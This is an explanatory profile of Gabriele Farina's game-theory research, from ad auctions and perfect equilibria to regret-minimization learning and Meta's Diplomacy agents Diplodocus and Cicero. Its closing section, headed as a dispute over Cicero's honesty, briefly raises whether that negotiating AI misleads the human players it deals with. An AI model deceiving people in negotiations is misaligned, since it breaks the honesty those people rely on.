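# The career and research of Gabriele Farina, from Politecnico di Milano to MIT

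## Who is Gabriele Farina, and how did he come to game theory in Milan?

Gabriele Farina is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome also depends on what others decide. He mostly studies games in which the players have different information, such as poker, auctions and negotiations. He is an assistant professor in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science (EECS) and leads research at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS). His homepage also lists an affiliation with MIT's Operations Research Center.

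| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Until 2016 at the latest | Undergraduate in automation and control engineering, Politecnico di Milano |
| By November 2016 to May 2023 | Doctoral student in computer science, Carnegie Mellon University, under Tuomas Sandholm |
| 2022–2023 | Research scientist at Meta's AI research group, FAIR, for one year |
| Since September 2023 | Assistant professor, MIT |

Farina listed a Milan address on a paper of November 2015 and a Pittsburgh address on one of November 2016, so he began his doctorate between those dates. He submitted his thesis, *Game-Theoretic Decision Making in Imperfect-Information Games* (2023), in May of that year. MIT School of Engineering's *Gabriele Farina*, a notice from before his arrival, says he will join "in September" and describes him as still at Meta and finishing his doctorate, which places his start at MIT in September 2023.

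At 16 Farina wrote a program that worked out the best move in a board game, but at the Politecnico he enrolled in an engineering degree, automation and control. In *Games people — and machines — play*, a May 2026 MIT News profile, he recalls finding that he was less interested in using known techniques than in "understanding and extending their foundations". He moved towards theory, though he still wanted to see it applied. His adviser, Nicola Gatti, a professor of computer science and engineering, introduced him to research questions in computational game theory and encouraged him to apply for a PhD. Farina says he did not know what a PhD was. He started one at Carnegie Mellon a month after graduating.

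Gatti had published on computing "perfect" equilibria in 2011 and on ad auctions in 2013, but the central problem in each area was still open. Farina's first papers, co-written with Gatti, took up these two problems. Farina thanks "Nicola" among his mentors in his thesis, and the two also wrote about correlated equilibrium during Farina's doctorate.

### Games, equilibria and regret

A game has imperfect information when some players know things that others do not. Theorists usually write such a game in extensive form, as a tree of successive moves, chance events and observations. Farina introduces the idea with Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker. A dealer gives each of two players one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King, so the tree starts with six equally likely branches. The first player checks or bets a dollar, the second responds, and the higher card wins unless somebody folds.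 A first player who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King. The two corresponding points in the tree therefore form one *information set*, and the player must act the same way at both. A strategy assigns a probability to every action at every information set.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each hand with probability one third. That game can be solved by hand, but games with large trees require an algorithm, and the most scalable methods known come from learning. A player plays the game repeatedly and tracks *regret*, which is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned over the past rounds.

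Regret matching, a rule devised by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, turns that record into a strategy. For each action, the player adds up what the action would have scored minus what the player did score. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, the player chooses all actions with equal probability. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the opponent plays rock, then scissors, then paper. Triples are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

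| Round | Learner's probabilities | Opponent | What each hand would earn | Learner's expected payoff | Total regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | 1, −1, 0 | −1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | −2/3 | 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 |

After round one, the learner regrets not having played paper, so it switches to paper entirely and loses to scissors. By the end of round three, the opponent has played each move once, so any fixed choice would have broken even, while the learner is down 5/3. Its total regret is now the same for all three moves, so it goes back to mixing evenly in round four.

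The average regret at this point is 5/9 per round. Under regret matching, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does, so the average falls to zero. Any rule with that property counts as *no-regret learning*. If both players in a two-player zero-sum game (one where each player's gain is the other's loss) learn this way, their strategies averaged over all rounds converge to a Nash equilibrium, though their strategies in the latest round may not.

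In games with more than two players, or with payoffs that do not cancel out, no-regret learning generally leads to a different outcome. A *correlated equilibrium* is a scheme in which a mediator recommends moves to the players and no player gains by disobeying. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a crossing. The driver who sees red has no reason to go, knowing that the other sees green. Hart and Mas-Colell showed that players reach this kind of equilibrium, on average over the rounds, if they also come to have no regret about swaps of the form "every time I played this action, I should have played that one". Their result covers games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. One of the main questions of Farina's doctorate was whether and how it extends to game trees, where players can move in sequence.

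### Selling ads to people who stop reading

The first Milan paper, *Ad auctions and cascade model* (Farina and Gatti, 2015), appeared at the AAAI conference in 2016. It is about the auctions in which advertisers bid for slots beside search results, a market worth about $50 billion in the United States in 2014. Farina and Gatti asked which auction the search engine should run and which model of user behavior the auction should use.

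Search engines mostly ran the generalized second-price auction (GSP), which ranks ads by bid and charges each advertiser a price set by the next bid down. Advertisers can gain by misstating what a click is worth to them. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG) instead picks the arrangement of ads with the highest total value and charges each advertiser the loss its presence causes the others. Bidding honestly is each advertiser's best strategy under VCG, whatever the others do, provided its model of the user is correct.

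The usual model assumes that users read from the top down and that the chance they read on depends only on the slot. In the cascade model, that chance also depends on the ad. A user who has looked at ad *a* in slot *s* goes on to the next slot with probability λₛ × cₐ, where λₛ belongs to the slot and cₐ to the ad. The chance of a click on an ad is its quality multiplied by all the λ's and c's above it. An ad that gives users what they wanted, or annoys them enough, makes them stop reading, so the ads below it get fewer clicks.

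A small example shows how much value GSP can lose. Suppose there are ten slots and ten ads, and readers don't drop off between slots unless an ad makes them stop. Ad A is worth 1 per view, but every reader stops after seeing it. The other nine ads are worth 0.99 per view each, and no reader stops after them. The best arrangement puts ad A last, for a total value of 9.91. Now suppose that under GSP ad A's advertiser bids 1 and the others bid nothing. Ad A gets the top slot for free, and the others can't displace it without bidding more than a view is worth to them. No advertiser can gain by changing its bid, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a total value of 1.

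With *K* slots, the loss can thus approach a factor of *K*, but it cannot exceed that if no advertiser bids above its true value. If advertisers overbid, the loss has no limit. For the simpler user model, *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) puts the worst case at a factor of only about 1.28. The two cascade bounds are older than the Milan paper. The 2015 version presents them among its own lemmas, but in the journal version, *Adopting the Cascade Model in Ad Auctions* (2017), Farina and Gatti credit the proofs to Giotis and Karlin (2008).

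The journal article mainly adds results about the best equilibrium and revenue. Even the best GSP equilibrium can lose a factor of at least *K*/2 when nobody overbids. The auctioneer's revenue can be arbitrarily lower than under VCG with the cascade model and, in some instances, arbitrarily higher, which surprised Farina and Gatti. Switching to VCG while keeping the old user model does not help much. Honest bidding is then no longer the best policy in general, the loss can still reach a factor of *K*, and there may be no equilibrium if advertisers can overbid. These are all worst-case results and do not measure how large the losses usually are.

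They recommended changing both the auction and the user model, but nobody had a fast method for finding the best arrangement under the cascade model. Most people believed the problem was hard, though no one had proved it. The exact algorithm from Gatti's 2013 work could handle about 40 ads in real time, but auctions can have more than a thousand.

Farina and Gatti first discard ads that will never get a slot. If one ad beats another on both value per view and the share of users who read on, the better ad always belongs above the other, so any ad with at least *K* such superiors can be dropped. On auction data from Yahoo, the number of ads left grew only with the logarithm of the number at the start. A second algorithm colours the ads at random with *K* colours and finds the best arrangement that uses each colour once. Repeated often enough, it finds the true optimum with any desired probability.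 The 2015 paper reports optimal arrangements for up to 1,000 ads and ten slots in under a second, but the journal version recommends the method for real-time use only with five slots or fewer. A third algorithm is approximate, takes about 0.005 seconds, and reached 99.2% of the optimal value on average. Farina and Gatti could prove only in special cases that it always reaches at least half the optimal value, and conjectured that this holds in general.

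Truthful bidding remains optimal despite the shortcuts because each algorithm picks the best arrangement from a set that does not depend on the bids, and VCG-style payments preserve truthfulness for any such rule.

### Playing well after a mistake

The second line of work begins with a defect of Nash equilibrium itself. Farina illustrates it with this tree, where each pair gives the payoff to player 1 and then to player 2:

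```
Player 1
├─ a → (1, −1)
└─ b → Player 2
        ├─ l → (0, 0)
        └─ r → (−5, 5)
```

Suppose player 1 chooses *a* and player 2 plans to choose *l*. Player 1 would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to *b*, and player 2 would gain nothing by changing plans, because player 2 never gets to move. The strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 plays *b* by mistake, player 2 follows the plan and gets 0 instead of a possible 5. This is a weakness in a program that plays against people, because people make mistakes.

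The classic fix, subgame perfection, requires best play in every subgame, meaning every part of the tree that forms a game of its own. This works in the example above but can fail when information is hidden. For example, player 1 could have a third action *c*, after which *l* gives payoffs (−1, 1) and *r* gives (−5, 5), and player 2 might be unable to tell *b* from *c*. Player 2 should still choose *r*, which gives them 5 either way. But no subgame starts at player 2's information set, so subgame perfection does not rule out the bad plan.

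Reinhard Selten's answer, in 1975, was to require players to choose every action at every decision point with at least some small probability ε, as if their hands trembled. An *extensive-form perfect equilibrium* is a limit of Nash equilibria of these modified games as ε shrinks to zero. In the first tree, player 2 now gets to move with probability at least ε, so the choice matters and *r* gets all the probability the rule allows. In the limit, player 1 plays *a* and still gets 1, and player 2 plays *r* if player 1 slips.

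In 2006, Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen left open the question of how hard it is to compute an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, presented at AAAI in 2017, proved that it is no harder than computing a Nash equilibrium. For two-player zero-sum games, there is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the game tree. For two-player games with general payoffs, the problem is PPAD-complete, as is computing a Nash equilibrium. Most researchers think no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems, though there are methods that reach a solution by following a path of steps that are each quick to compute.

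One half of this is easy: every perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so the problem cannot be easier. The other half took work, because Selten's definition treats each decision point as a separate player, and the probability of reaching the end of a path is then a product of many unknowns. Farina and Gatti switched to the *sequence form*, which has one unknown for each sequence of a player's own moves, namely the product of the probabilities along it. Writing *r(q)* for the weight of a sequence *q*, and *qa* for the same sequence with action *a* added, the tremble becomes

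r(qa) ≥ ε · r(q),

which is linear in the unknowns. The equilibrium conditions then turn into a linear complementarity problem, a standard type for which an algorithm by Carlton Lemke exists, except that its entries are polynomials in ε.

ε still has to shrink toward zero. Solving the problem for ever smaller values would never end, so they looked for one value small enough to stand for all smaller ones. Whether a candidate solution stays valid depends on the signs of certain ratios of polynomials with integer coefficients. If no coefficient exceeds μ in size, such a ratio cannot change sign between 0 and 1/(2μ). They bounded the coefficients and found that a suitable ε can be written with a number of digits polynomial in the size of the game. They then solve the problem at that value, keep the set of active variables, and set ε to 0. In zero-sum games, a symmetry in the payoffs cancels the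 only quadratic condition, leaving an ordinary linear program.

In the appendix, Farina and Gatti examine algorithms for the same task that Gatti himself had published with C. Iuliano in 2011, without proofs. They give a one-player game in which one version returns the wrong answer. They found no counterexample for the other, but also no argument that its computations stay manageable, since the degree of the polynomials can grow exponentially.

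The theorem answered a theoretical question but was of little direct use for writing poker programs. Farina says in his thesis that the method scales badly because it has to calculate with extremely small fractions. A practical algorithm came later, in his work with Sandholm. The thesis also notes that nobody knew how to efficiently compute *proper* equilibria, in which more harmful mistakes must also be less likely, in imperfect-information trees. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026), which cites the result with Gatti, gives a method for zero-sum games.

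## What did he prove during his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon?

Tuomas Sandholm, Farina's adviser at Carnegie Mellon, studies how to compute equilibria in large games. His group built Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2017. Farina's dissertation aimed to extend to game trees what theorists already knew about one-shot games, in which all players act once and at the same time. Theorists had simple learning rules that lead to correlated equilibrium in these games. They also had rules for *coarse* correlated equilibrium, a weaker notion in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing the recommendation. These rules are *uncoupled*: each player adjusts to their own payoffs without needing to know the other players' payoffs.

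In theory, treating each complete plan as a single action turns a tree into a one-shot game, but there can be too many plans for this to be practical. A player who may face ten different two-way decisions, depending on what they observe, has up to 1,024 plans. With a hundred such decisions, the number is about 10³⁰. Farina wanted methods whose computation time grows with the size of the tree rather than the number of plans.

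### One small learner per decision

In *Regret Circuits* (2018), Farina, Kroer and Sandholm showed how to build a no-regret learner for a complicated set of strategies from learners for simpler sets. Each of these simpler learners outputs a strategy every round and then receives the payoffs, and the "circuit" is the way they are connected.

Suppose a player needs one strategy for holding a Jack and another for holding a King. Two learners can run side by side, one for each card, and the total regret is the sum of their regrets. If the player must instead choose between two branches of the game tree, a learner for each branch produces a strategy for it, and a third learner sets the probability of each branch based on how well those strategies have performed. The total regret is then at most the third learner's regret plus the larger of the other two.

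A player's side of a game tree consists entirely of observations and choices, so these two constructions, applied from the bottom up, cover all of it. The resulting algorithm, with one small learner at each decision point, is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues had published in 2008. Total regret in the tree is at most the sum of the local regrets, counting negative ones as zero.

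Kuhn poker shows how the pieces interact. Suppose Player 1 holds the Queen and each player has put a dollar in the pot. With the King, the opponent always bets after a check and calls a bet. With the Jack, the opponent folds to a bet and bets half the time after a check. Player 1 starts by choosing each action with probability 1/2 at both decision points.

| Decision with the Queen | Value of each option | Value of the even mix | Regret |
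|---|---|---|---|
| After checking and facing a bet | Call −1/2, fold −3/4 | −5/8 | Call 1/8, fold −1/8 |
| First move | Check −3/8, bet −1/2 | −7/16 | Check 1/16, bet −1/16 |

The values in the first row count only the cases in which the opponent bets, weighted by how often they occur. The value of checking combines their mix, −5/8, with the 1/4 that player 1 earns on average when the opponent checks with the Jack. Under regret matching, player 1 will check and call in the next round. If calling later starts to lose money, the value of checking will fall, and the learner at the first move will adjust.

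The circuits explained an existing algorithm and made it easier to design new ones. The most successful new one was *predictive* CFR, in which the learner receives a guess about the next round's payoffs before choosing a strategy. The usual guess is that they will equal the last round's. Standard optimization methods already had predictive versions, but regret matching, which people preferred in practice, did not. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm constructed one in *Faster Game Solving via Predictive Blackwell Approachability* (2020). Blackwell approachability is a framework for repeated games with vectors as payoffs, in which a player tries to steer the average payoff into a target region. If the vector lists the regret for each action, the target is the region where no regret is positive. They showed that running one of the standard methods in this game produces regret matching, and that running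 another produces regret matching⁺, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every round. Using the predictive versions of the standard methods instead gave predictive versions of both algorithms.

In the new rule, the player adds the predicted regrets to the accumulated ones before turning them into probabilities. The bound on regret grows with the square root of the summed squared prediction errors, so it stays small when the predictions are accurate, and even poor predictions raise it by only a constant factor over the bound without predictions.

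Farina compared predictive CFR, the algorithm in his thesis, with CFR⁺ and discounted CFR, the fastest earlier variants, and with linear CFR, a relative of discounted CFR. He ran them on nine two-player zero-sum games and measured how far the players' strategies were from a Nash equilibrium. Each iteration required almost the same amount of computation for all four algorithms. In versions of Battleship and a pursuit game, predictive CFR's distance from equilibrium was three to six orders of magnitude smaller than the others' after 500 iterations, and about ten orders smaller after 2,000. In Goofspiel, a bidding card game, it was half to one order of magnitude smaller.

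Discounted CFR, however, was fastest on Leduc poker, a small research version of the game, and on an endgame from full-scale poker. Predictive CFR was slightly faster than CFR⁺ on Leduc and about equal to it on the endgame. Its predictions were less accurate in the endgame, with an average error of around 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁵ in Goofspiel. The poker results are an awkward exception because most of these algorithms were developed for poker. The earlier paper had found the same pattern on 18 games, with predictive CFR ahead on all but two of the poker games.

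In 2024 Hang Xu and colleagues combined prediction with discounting in an algorithm called PDCFR⁺. Predictive CFR performs better in experiments than theory guarantees. Its proven convergence rate is 1/√T after *T* rounds, the same as for ordinary CFR, while other methods in the thesis have a proven rate of 1/T for two-player zero-sum games.

### Correlated equilibrium without a mediator

Farina is probably best known for a result about games with any number of players and any payoffs. The traffic-light example had only one crossing, but on a longer trip a driver meets a series of lights and sees each only on reaching it. In 2008 Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges defined the *extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (EFCE) for such situations. The mediator draws a recommendation for every decision point before the game starts but reveals each one only when the player gets there. A player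 who disobeys gets no further recommendations. The scheme is an EFCE if nobody can gain by disobeying at any point.

Hart and Mas-Colell's regret about swaps is too simple for a game tree, because a player who disobeys at one point changes which decisions come later and gets no advice on them. A *trigger deviation* replaces the swap. It consists of a decision point, an action and a plan for the rest of the game. The player obeys the mediator until it recommends that action at that point, then ignores all advice and follows the plan. For example, a driver might decide to turn right and go home along the river if the second light is red. *Trigger regret* is how much more the player would have earned over the past rounds with the best deviation of this kind.

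If every player's average trigger regret goes to zero, their history of play approaches the set of EFCEs. A mediator could pick one of the *T* past rounds at random and tell each player to do what they did in that round. The recommendations would be correlated because they all come from the same round. Against this mediator, a trigger deviation would gain a player exactly what it would have gained on average over the past rounds, which is at most the player's trigger regret divided by *T*. The players don't need an actual mediator, and they don't have to coordinate.

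The corresponding fact about one-shot games had been known for more than 20 years when Andrea Celli, Alberto Marchesi, Farina and Gatti published *No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2020). Keeping trigger regret low efficiently was difficult because applying the one-shot rule to complete plans meant tracking exponentially many of them. CFR took little computation, but its variants were only known to reach the coarse equilibrium in which players commit before the game begins. The 2020 paper gave the first efficient uncoupled rule that reaches EFCE.

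The version in the *Journal of the ACM*, *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021), builds the learner from regret circuits. For each trigger, a copy of CFR learns which plan to follow after it. Another learner, such as regret matching, assigns weights to the triggers. Together they produce a weighted mix of deviations each round, and over time these mixes do nearly as well as the best single deviation.

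In the last step, the algorithm finds a strategy that the current mix of deviations leaves unchanged. By playing it, the player earns exactly what the mix would have earned, which is nearly as much as the best single deviation would have earned. The player therefore has low trigger regret. This regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the players approach EFCE at a rate of 1/√T.

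The 2020 paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and the journal version appeared in 2022. Later work reduced the computation the method needs and made it converge faster. Finding the unchanged strategy is slow because it requires computing a stationary distribution, the long-run distribution of a random process, at each decision point. *Efficient Decentralized Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Coarse Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) avoids this step by using a weaker equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow each recommendation before seeing it. Ioannis Anagnostides, another of Sandholm's students, then worked with Farina, Kroer, Celli and Sandholm on *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022). They replaced the component learners with predictive ones and improved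 the rate to 1/T^(3/4). In 2023 Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm improved it to log T / T.

None of these rules lets the players choose which EFCE they reach, and it may be a bad one for everybody. Farina and Sandholm showed in 2020 that finding the EFCE with the highest total payoff takes only polynomial time in two-player games where both players see every chance event, such as a public roll of dice.

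### From 1/√T to log T / T

The 1/√T rate is hard to beat against an opponent who may do anything. But when all players use the same learning rule, their strategies change gradually, so each round's payoffs predict the next round's well. Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich used this in 2021 to prove a rate of log⁴ T / T for one-shot games. Farina, Chung-Wei Lee, Haipeng Luo and Kroer extended the result to game trees in 2022. They found a way to run a classic one-shot learning rule over all complete plans without listing them, contradicting a long-held belief that this could not be done efficiently.

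Farina, Anagnostides, Luo, Lee, Kroer and Sandholm improved the rate to log T / T in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (2022). It applies to coarse correlated equilibrium in both one-shot games and trees, with any number of players. Leaving out constants, and writing η for the step size, the argument starts from a bound on each player's regret:

regret ≤ (log T)/η + η · (changes in the player's payoffs) − (1/η) · (changes in the player's own strategy)

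The changes are squared and summed over all rounds. A player's payoffs for each option change only because the other players change their strategies. So when the bounds for all players are added together and η is small, the negative terms outweigh the positive ones. The sum of all regrets is then at most a multiple of log T, minus a multiple of the total movement.

That would limit the total movement to a multiple of log T if regret could never be negative, but it can be, because a player who adapts well may beat every fixed strategy. The algorithm solves this by adding one coordinate to the strategy set, so that regret in the enlarged set equals the ordinary regret or zero, whichever is larger. Total movement is then at most a multiple of log T. The payoffs can't change by more than that either, so the first inequality limits each player's regret to the same order. The algorithm also uses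 a logarithmic penalty that prevents any coordinate from changing by more than a small fraction of itself in one round.

Here is how the rates compare after 10,000 rounds, with constants ignored and natural logarithms:

| Rate | Value at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1/√T | 0.01 |
| log⁴ T / T | 0.72 |
| log T / T | 0.0009 |

By this measure, the new rate is about eleven times better than 1/√T. The log⁴ T rate is far worse than 1/√T at this point and becomes better only after about 200 billion rounds.

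The logarithmic bound has large constants. For one-shot games with payoffs between −1 and 1, Farina bounds each player's total regret after *T* rounds by 12 + 256n(d + 1) log T, where *n* is the number of players and *d* the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, with two players and three actions, this comes to about 18,900 after 10,000 rounds, or 1.89 per round. Regret in that game can never exceed 2 per round, so the bound is almost uninformative. The standard bound for plain regret matching is about 0.035 per round after the same number of rounds, and the logarithmic bound becomes better only after roughly 120 million rounds. For trees, the constant also grows with the square of a measure of the strategy set's size.

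These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm does better in practice. In the thesis, regret grew roughly as log T over 100,000 rounds in four small games, including three-player Kuhn poker. Farina used a step size of 0.5 in those runs, but the theorem allows at most 1/256 even for a two-player one-shot game, so the experiments support the rate without testing the algorithm under the conditions of the proof.

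The fast rate also requires all players to use the algorithm. Against arbitrary opponents, an adaptive version falls back to regret of order √T. Each update requires solving a polynomial-time optimization problem about log log T times, while CFR needs only a pass over the tree, which takes time linear in the tree's size. In 2025 Farina, Ashkan Soleymani and Georgios Piliouras reduced the factor *d* in one-shot games to log² *d*, a large improvement when players have many actions.

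### Teams, kidneys and awards

Farina also studied games between two teams whose members may plan together beforehand but can't communicate during play, like partners in bridge. With Celli, Gatti and Sandholm, he connected the search for a team's best plan to the geometry of correlated strategies, which led to faster algorithms. Outside the thesis, he worked with John Dickerson and Sandholm on kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors. Their 2017 paper allowed more complicated trades, such as two donors each giving a kidney in return for one patient receiving one.

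Facebook awarded him a fellowship in 2019 that supported him through 2020. His fellowship profile listed advertising markets and the optimization problems behind equilibrium computation among his main interests.

The dissertation, which also contains the theorem on perfect equilibria from Milan and a chapter on human-like play, received five honors:

- SIGecom's *Doctoral Dissertation Award* for 2023 went to Farina. SIGecom is the group for economics and computation within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and its citation credits the thesis with "resolving recognized open problems".
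- ACM SIGAI, the ACM's artificial intelligence group, and the AI association AAAI split their joint 2023 award between Farina and Jonathan Frankle of MIT, who had written about sparse neural networks.
- The ACM gave him one of its two honorable mentions for 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization that later made him a fellow.
- IFAAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award*, for work on autonomous agents, went to Niclas Boehmer of TU Berlin, with Farina and Evi Micha of the University of Toronto as runners-up.
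- Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science gave him its own dissertation award, which MIT's *Gabriele Farina receives 2023 SIGecom Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2024) lists among his honors.

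## What did he contribute to Meta's Diplomacy agents?

Farina began working with Meta's researchers on programs that play Diplomacy while he was still at Carnegie Mellon, and he spent his year at FAIR on them. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe with 34 supply centers. A player who controls 18 centers wins outright. If nobody does, the players split the score in proportion to the square of the number of centers each holds. The average score is one seventh, or about 14%.

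Each turn, players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then reveal their orders at once. Two units of equal strength usually block each other, so an attacker needs support, often from another player's units. Players therefore depend on alliances, but no rule requires them to keep their promises. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

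Programs became superhuman at chess, Go and poker by training against copies of themselves, a method called self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, because many conventions for dealing with allies can work and people use only a few of them. For example, copies of a program that could talk to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Meta's DORA, which learned Diplomacy by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it did poorly unless the other players were copies of it. An expert who reviewed some of its games thought it didn't account for human vindictiveness.

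### Staying close to human play

The obvious alternative is to train a network to imitate people, but such networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning. Farina was one of three equal first authors. Their method, piKL, starts from an *anchor policy* τ, which gives the probability that a human would choose each action. The player then looks for a strategy π that maximizes

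expected payoff − λ · KL(π‖τ),

where KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two strategies are the same and grows as π moves away from τ. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. At the best strategy, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't bring any gain, which gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ),

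where u(a) is the payoff of action *a*. Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time, but it earns 0 and the second earns 1.

| λ | Probability of the first action | Probability of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.46. In a real game, the payoffs depend on what the other players do, so piKL runs as a no-regret learning rule. All players repeatedly update their strategies based on each action's average payoff so far and how likely the anchor strategy is to choose it.

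Planning also improved predictions of human moves, presumably because people plan too. In chess and Go, a standard search method already has nearly the same effect as the penalty. Adding this search to an imitation network raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. Some settings both improved predictions and beat the plain network in more than 90% of games. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better.

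### Why λ varies

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally attached to habit. The next version, DiL-piKL, draws λ from a probability distribution in every round of planning, as if each player could be one of several types. In the example above, a planner that assumes λ = 0.1 assigns the customary action a probability of less than 1 in 2,000. If half the players have λ = 1, the actual probability is about 0.38, so the planner would often be wrong. The agent chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it mostly pursues its own payoff while still accounting for human habits in others.

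*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) credits Farina mainly with DiL-piKL, alongside three colleagues, and with the theory, which it credits to him alone. The theory shows that each type's regret, measured with the penalty included, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The usual proof fails because the penalty's slope grows without bound as a probability approaches zero. In two-player zero-sum games, the latest strategies also converge to the single equilibrium of the penalized game, whereas ordinary regret matching guarantees convergence only for average strategies. The convergence result doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy, so the evidence for the method there is largely experimental.

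### Diplodocus

The team used DiL-piKL to train an agent called Diplodocus, which has one network that estimates the value of a position and another that proposes plausible moves. On each turn of self-play, DiL-piKL computes a strategy for each player, and both networks learn from the result. The human anchor stays fixed during training, which keeps the agent from drifting from human conventions. During a game, Diplodocus considers up to 30 likely actions per player and looks one turn ahead.

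The team tested two versions in a no-press tournament with 62 human participants. They trained Diplodocus-Low with a wider range of λ than Diplodocus-High, including much lower values. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The rankings include the 43 participants who played at least five games, and use Elo ratings adjusted for the strength of opponents and the country each player was assigned.

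| Player | Rank | Elo | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

BRBot learned to play against programs that only imitated people. The tournament was too small to separate BRBot clearly from Diplodocus, and the results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The difference was clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% against a mixed field and BRBot scored 18%.

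Three human experts reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's strength "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". The paper received an honorable mention in the outstanding paper awards at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference.

### Cicero

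Cicero played the full game, including the negotiations. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented it in *Science* in December 2022. It joined a planner to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the link between them was the *intent*, a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to. The team labeled the messages from 40,408 human games with the moves they implied, and the language model learned to write messages that fit a given set of moves. During a game, Cicero worked as follows:

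1. A network trained on human games read the board and the conversation with another player, and predicted what that player and Cicero would do. These predictions served as the anchor.
2. DiL-piKL adjusted the predictions for what each of the two stood to gain. Cicero did this separately for every opponent.
3. Cicero chose the move that did best against the predicted moves, with a small penalty for departing from what a human would do after the same conversation.
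4. For the recipient, it selected the move that would help Cicero most among those the recipient was likely to make. The language model then wrote a message to fit both moves.
5. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away.

Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan. In one example, Cicero was fighting England and proposed a truce. If England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and it withdrew its own fleet. If England gave a hostile reply, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance of an attack and kept its armies on the coast.

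Experts judged unfiltered messages from 126 game situations. When the model was given intents, 93% of its messages matched the planned moves, compared with 83% for a model that saw only the board and the conversation.

Cicero used the method from the anchored-learning work to predict what players would do. A variant of piKL also kept play human-like during the self-play that trained Cicero to evaluate positions. The paper has 26 authors, and Farina is one of the 19 credited with developing algorithms, code and experiments. He is not among the 14 marked as equal contributors. His earlier papers link him closely to the planner, but there is no comparable evidence that he worked on the dialogue system.

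The team entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. Over 40 games, its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

The team didn't tell players in advance that they were facing an AI. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), people in earlier no-press games had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The team told participants about the AI after the experiment and asked for consent before publishing their conversations.

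### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Farina told MIT News in 2026 that the team had designed Cicero not to join alliances against its own interest. He also said Cicero could detect when a player was probably lying, because keeping to their own proposal would go against that player's incentives.

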